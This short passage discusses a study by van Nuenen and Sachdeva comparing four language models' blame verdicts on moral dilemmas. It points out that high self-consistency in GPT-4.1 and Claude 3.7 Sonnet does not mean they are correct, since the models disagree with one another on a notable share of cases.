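Comparing different models' verdicts would be more useful than asking one model again, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared four models. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each repeated their verdicts almost every time. But no two of the four models agreed on more than 77.3 per cent of the dilemmas, so these two assigned the blame differently on at least 22.7 per cent. If each dilemma has one correct verdict, at least one of the two was wrong whenever they disagreed, and in most of those cases it would have given the same wrong answer again.
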